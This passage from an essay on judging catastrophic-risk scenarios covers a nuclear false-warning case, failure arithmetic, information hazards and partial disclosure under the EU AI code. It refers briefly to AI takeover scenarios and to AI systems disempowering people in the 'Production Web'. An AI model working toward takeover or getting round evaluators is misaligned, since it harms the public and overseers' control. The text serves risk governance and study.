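| Scale | How far would the harm spread? | Unknown. The exchange could involve a few warheads or thousands. |
| Recovery | What could the survivors do? | Not explained. Some people would probably survive even the largest war. |
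| Warning signs | What could people notice beforehand? | Advisers who never query a summary, errors in routine summaries, and drills without false alarms. |

The scenario is fairly complete up to the leader's order. It supports a claim that AI could help start a nuclear war, but it has far too little detail on scale and recovery to support a claim about extinction.

The question about barriers usually needs more than a list. A second source of information is useless if it draws on the same radar data, if it arrives too late or if no one asks for it. Any one of these is enough, so this is an OR gate. If each has a 10 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, the second source fails

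1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

of the time, although each weakness looks minor. Halving one of them lowers the total only to 23 per cent, so the armed forces would have to fix all three.

Warning signs are the easiest item to neglect, because a story can be exciting without them, but they are also the item officials can use soonest. For example, an inspector could count how often advisers send a summary back for checking. If they never do, the danger is greater than the written procedures suggest. Even a scenario with answers to all eight questions can be very unlikely, because the questions only make it easier to see where evidence is lacking.

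### The case for withholding details

Carpenter and colleagues want the agency to publish every story. Publishing the story about a false warning would do little harm, but a story about an engineered disease that is detailed enough for an underwriter might also help an attacker.

In 2011 Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed data, such as the blueprint of a weapon, can be hazardous, but so can a general idea without any details, because it gives people something to try. Drawing attention to public facts can also be hazardous, because it can help an attacker pick out the papers that worry experts from among thousands of others. The fact that information is already on the internet therefore doesn't fully justify drawing attention to it.

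The main argument for withholding details is that a researcher can always release a finding later, but nobody can take it back once it has spread. A published finding may also help one malicious reader far more than it helps any of the thousands of well-meaning ones. Some people also refuse to describe how an AI might take over because their description could end up in the training data of later AI systems.

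Secrecy makes the argument harder to assess. A researcher with strong evidence and one with none can both say that the details are too dangerous to share, and outsiders can't tell them apart. People who work on biological risk complain that they often can't find out why a colleague disagrees with them. Weak claims can go uncorrected for years in these conditions, particularly if the few people who have seen the evidence work together and share the same assumptions.

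The secret evidence could be more or less alarming than the public evidence. Even an expert who knows why a certain attack would fail has a reason to keep quiet, because naming the obstacle would tell attackers what to work on.

### Ways to share part of the evidence

Researchers can replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, and publish the success rates. Outsiders can then check the statistics and debate the conclusions, but they can't fully check whether the harmless task is a good substitute without comparing it with the dangerous one.

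An author can also ask a specialist to review a text before publication. The reviewer's main question is whether the text tells attackers something they would not easily have found or noticed. Authors are badly placed to judge this themselves, since they want to publish and may not know what is common knowledge in the field. Governments also review research itself. Barrett and Baum mention that the American health department reviews risky biomedical projects before funding them, but add that a national board might have no say over research abroad and might never hear of a secret project.

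The EU's code combines a restricted report with a public summary. Before or shortly after releasing a model, a company must give the EU's AI Office its full report, blacking out passages only if national security law requires it. The report must contain the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best results. The company also publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, leaving out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

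This works only if the officials who read the full reports can judge them. The chapter's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. The company writes the public summary itself, and could use the removal of commercial secrets as an excuse to leave out embarrassing information.

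The code's rules on outside testers offer some protection against this. A company must give independent evaluators access to its models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. That exception is reasonable, but the company has an interest in overusing it.

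Carpenter and colleagues' method could also work with restricted stories. Several groups of underwriters, working separately, could read the same story in confidence and publish only their estimates. If one group put the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the public would learn that the evidence was weak without seeing it. Close agreement would be more reassuring, although groups that rely on the same experts can all make the same mistake.

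### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can often limit how wrong an estimate could be even when its author hides one step. Suppose that a route has four steps and that published evidence gives three of them a combined chance of 2 per cent. The author puts the hidden step at 20 per cent, so the whole route has a chance of

0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%

The hidden step's probability can't exceed 100 per cent, so the true overall figure can't exceed 2 per cent if the other three are right. Secrecy can therefore conceal an underestimate by a factor of at most five. The same limit applies to Righetti's calculation, where he partly withholds the reasoning behind a figure of 20 per cent. But secrecy can conceal an overestimate of any size, because the hidden step's true probability might be 1 in 10,000. Critics who suspect exaggeration therefore have more reason to demand an independent review of a hidden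 step than critics who suspect complacency.

Much of a causal account is safe to publish. Outsiders can check who might want to cause harm, how often people have tried, whether the steps follow from one another and whether the arithmetic is right. They can compare estimates of the scale of harm with past epidemics, famines and wars, and estimates of recovery with what is known about small populations. They can usually learn that a safeguard exists, who tested it and how often it failed. But only the people who can repair a safeguard should know the exact weakness that made it fail. Some warning signs must also stay private, because an attacker who knew what investigators look for could avoid it.

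The details that would be dangerous to publish are mostly in the middle of the biological route, where someone would have to make a weapon and get it past the safeguards. Details of cyberattacks and of weaknesses in particular nuclear command systems pose a similar danger. Elsewhere, the risk of misuse is a poor reason to leave out a causal step. Critch could have explained why food production stops in the Production Web without helping anyone disrupt it, and Kulveit and colleagues have since published an explanation.
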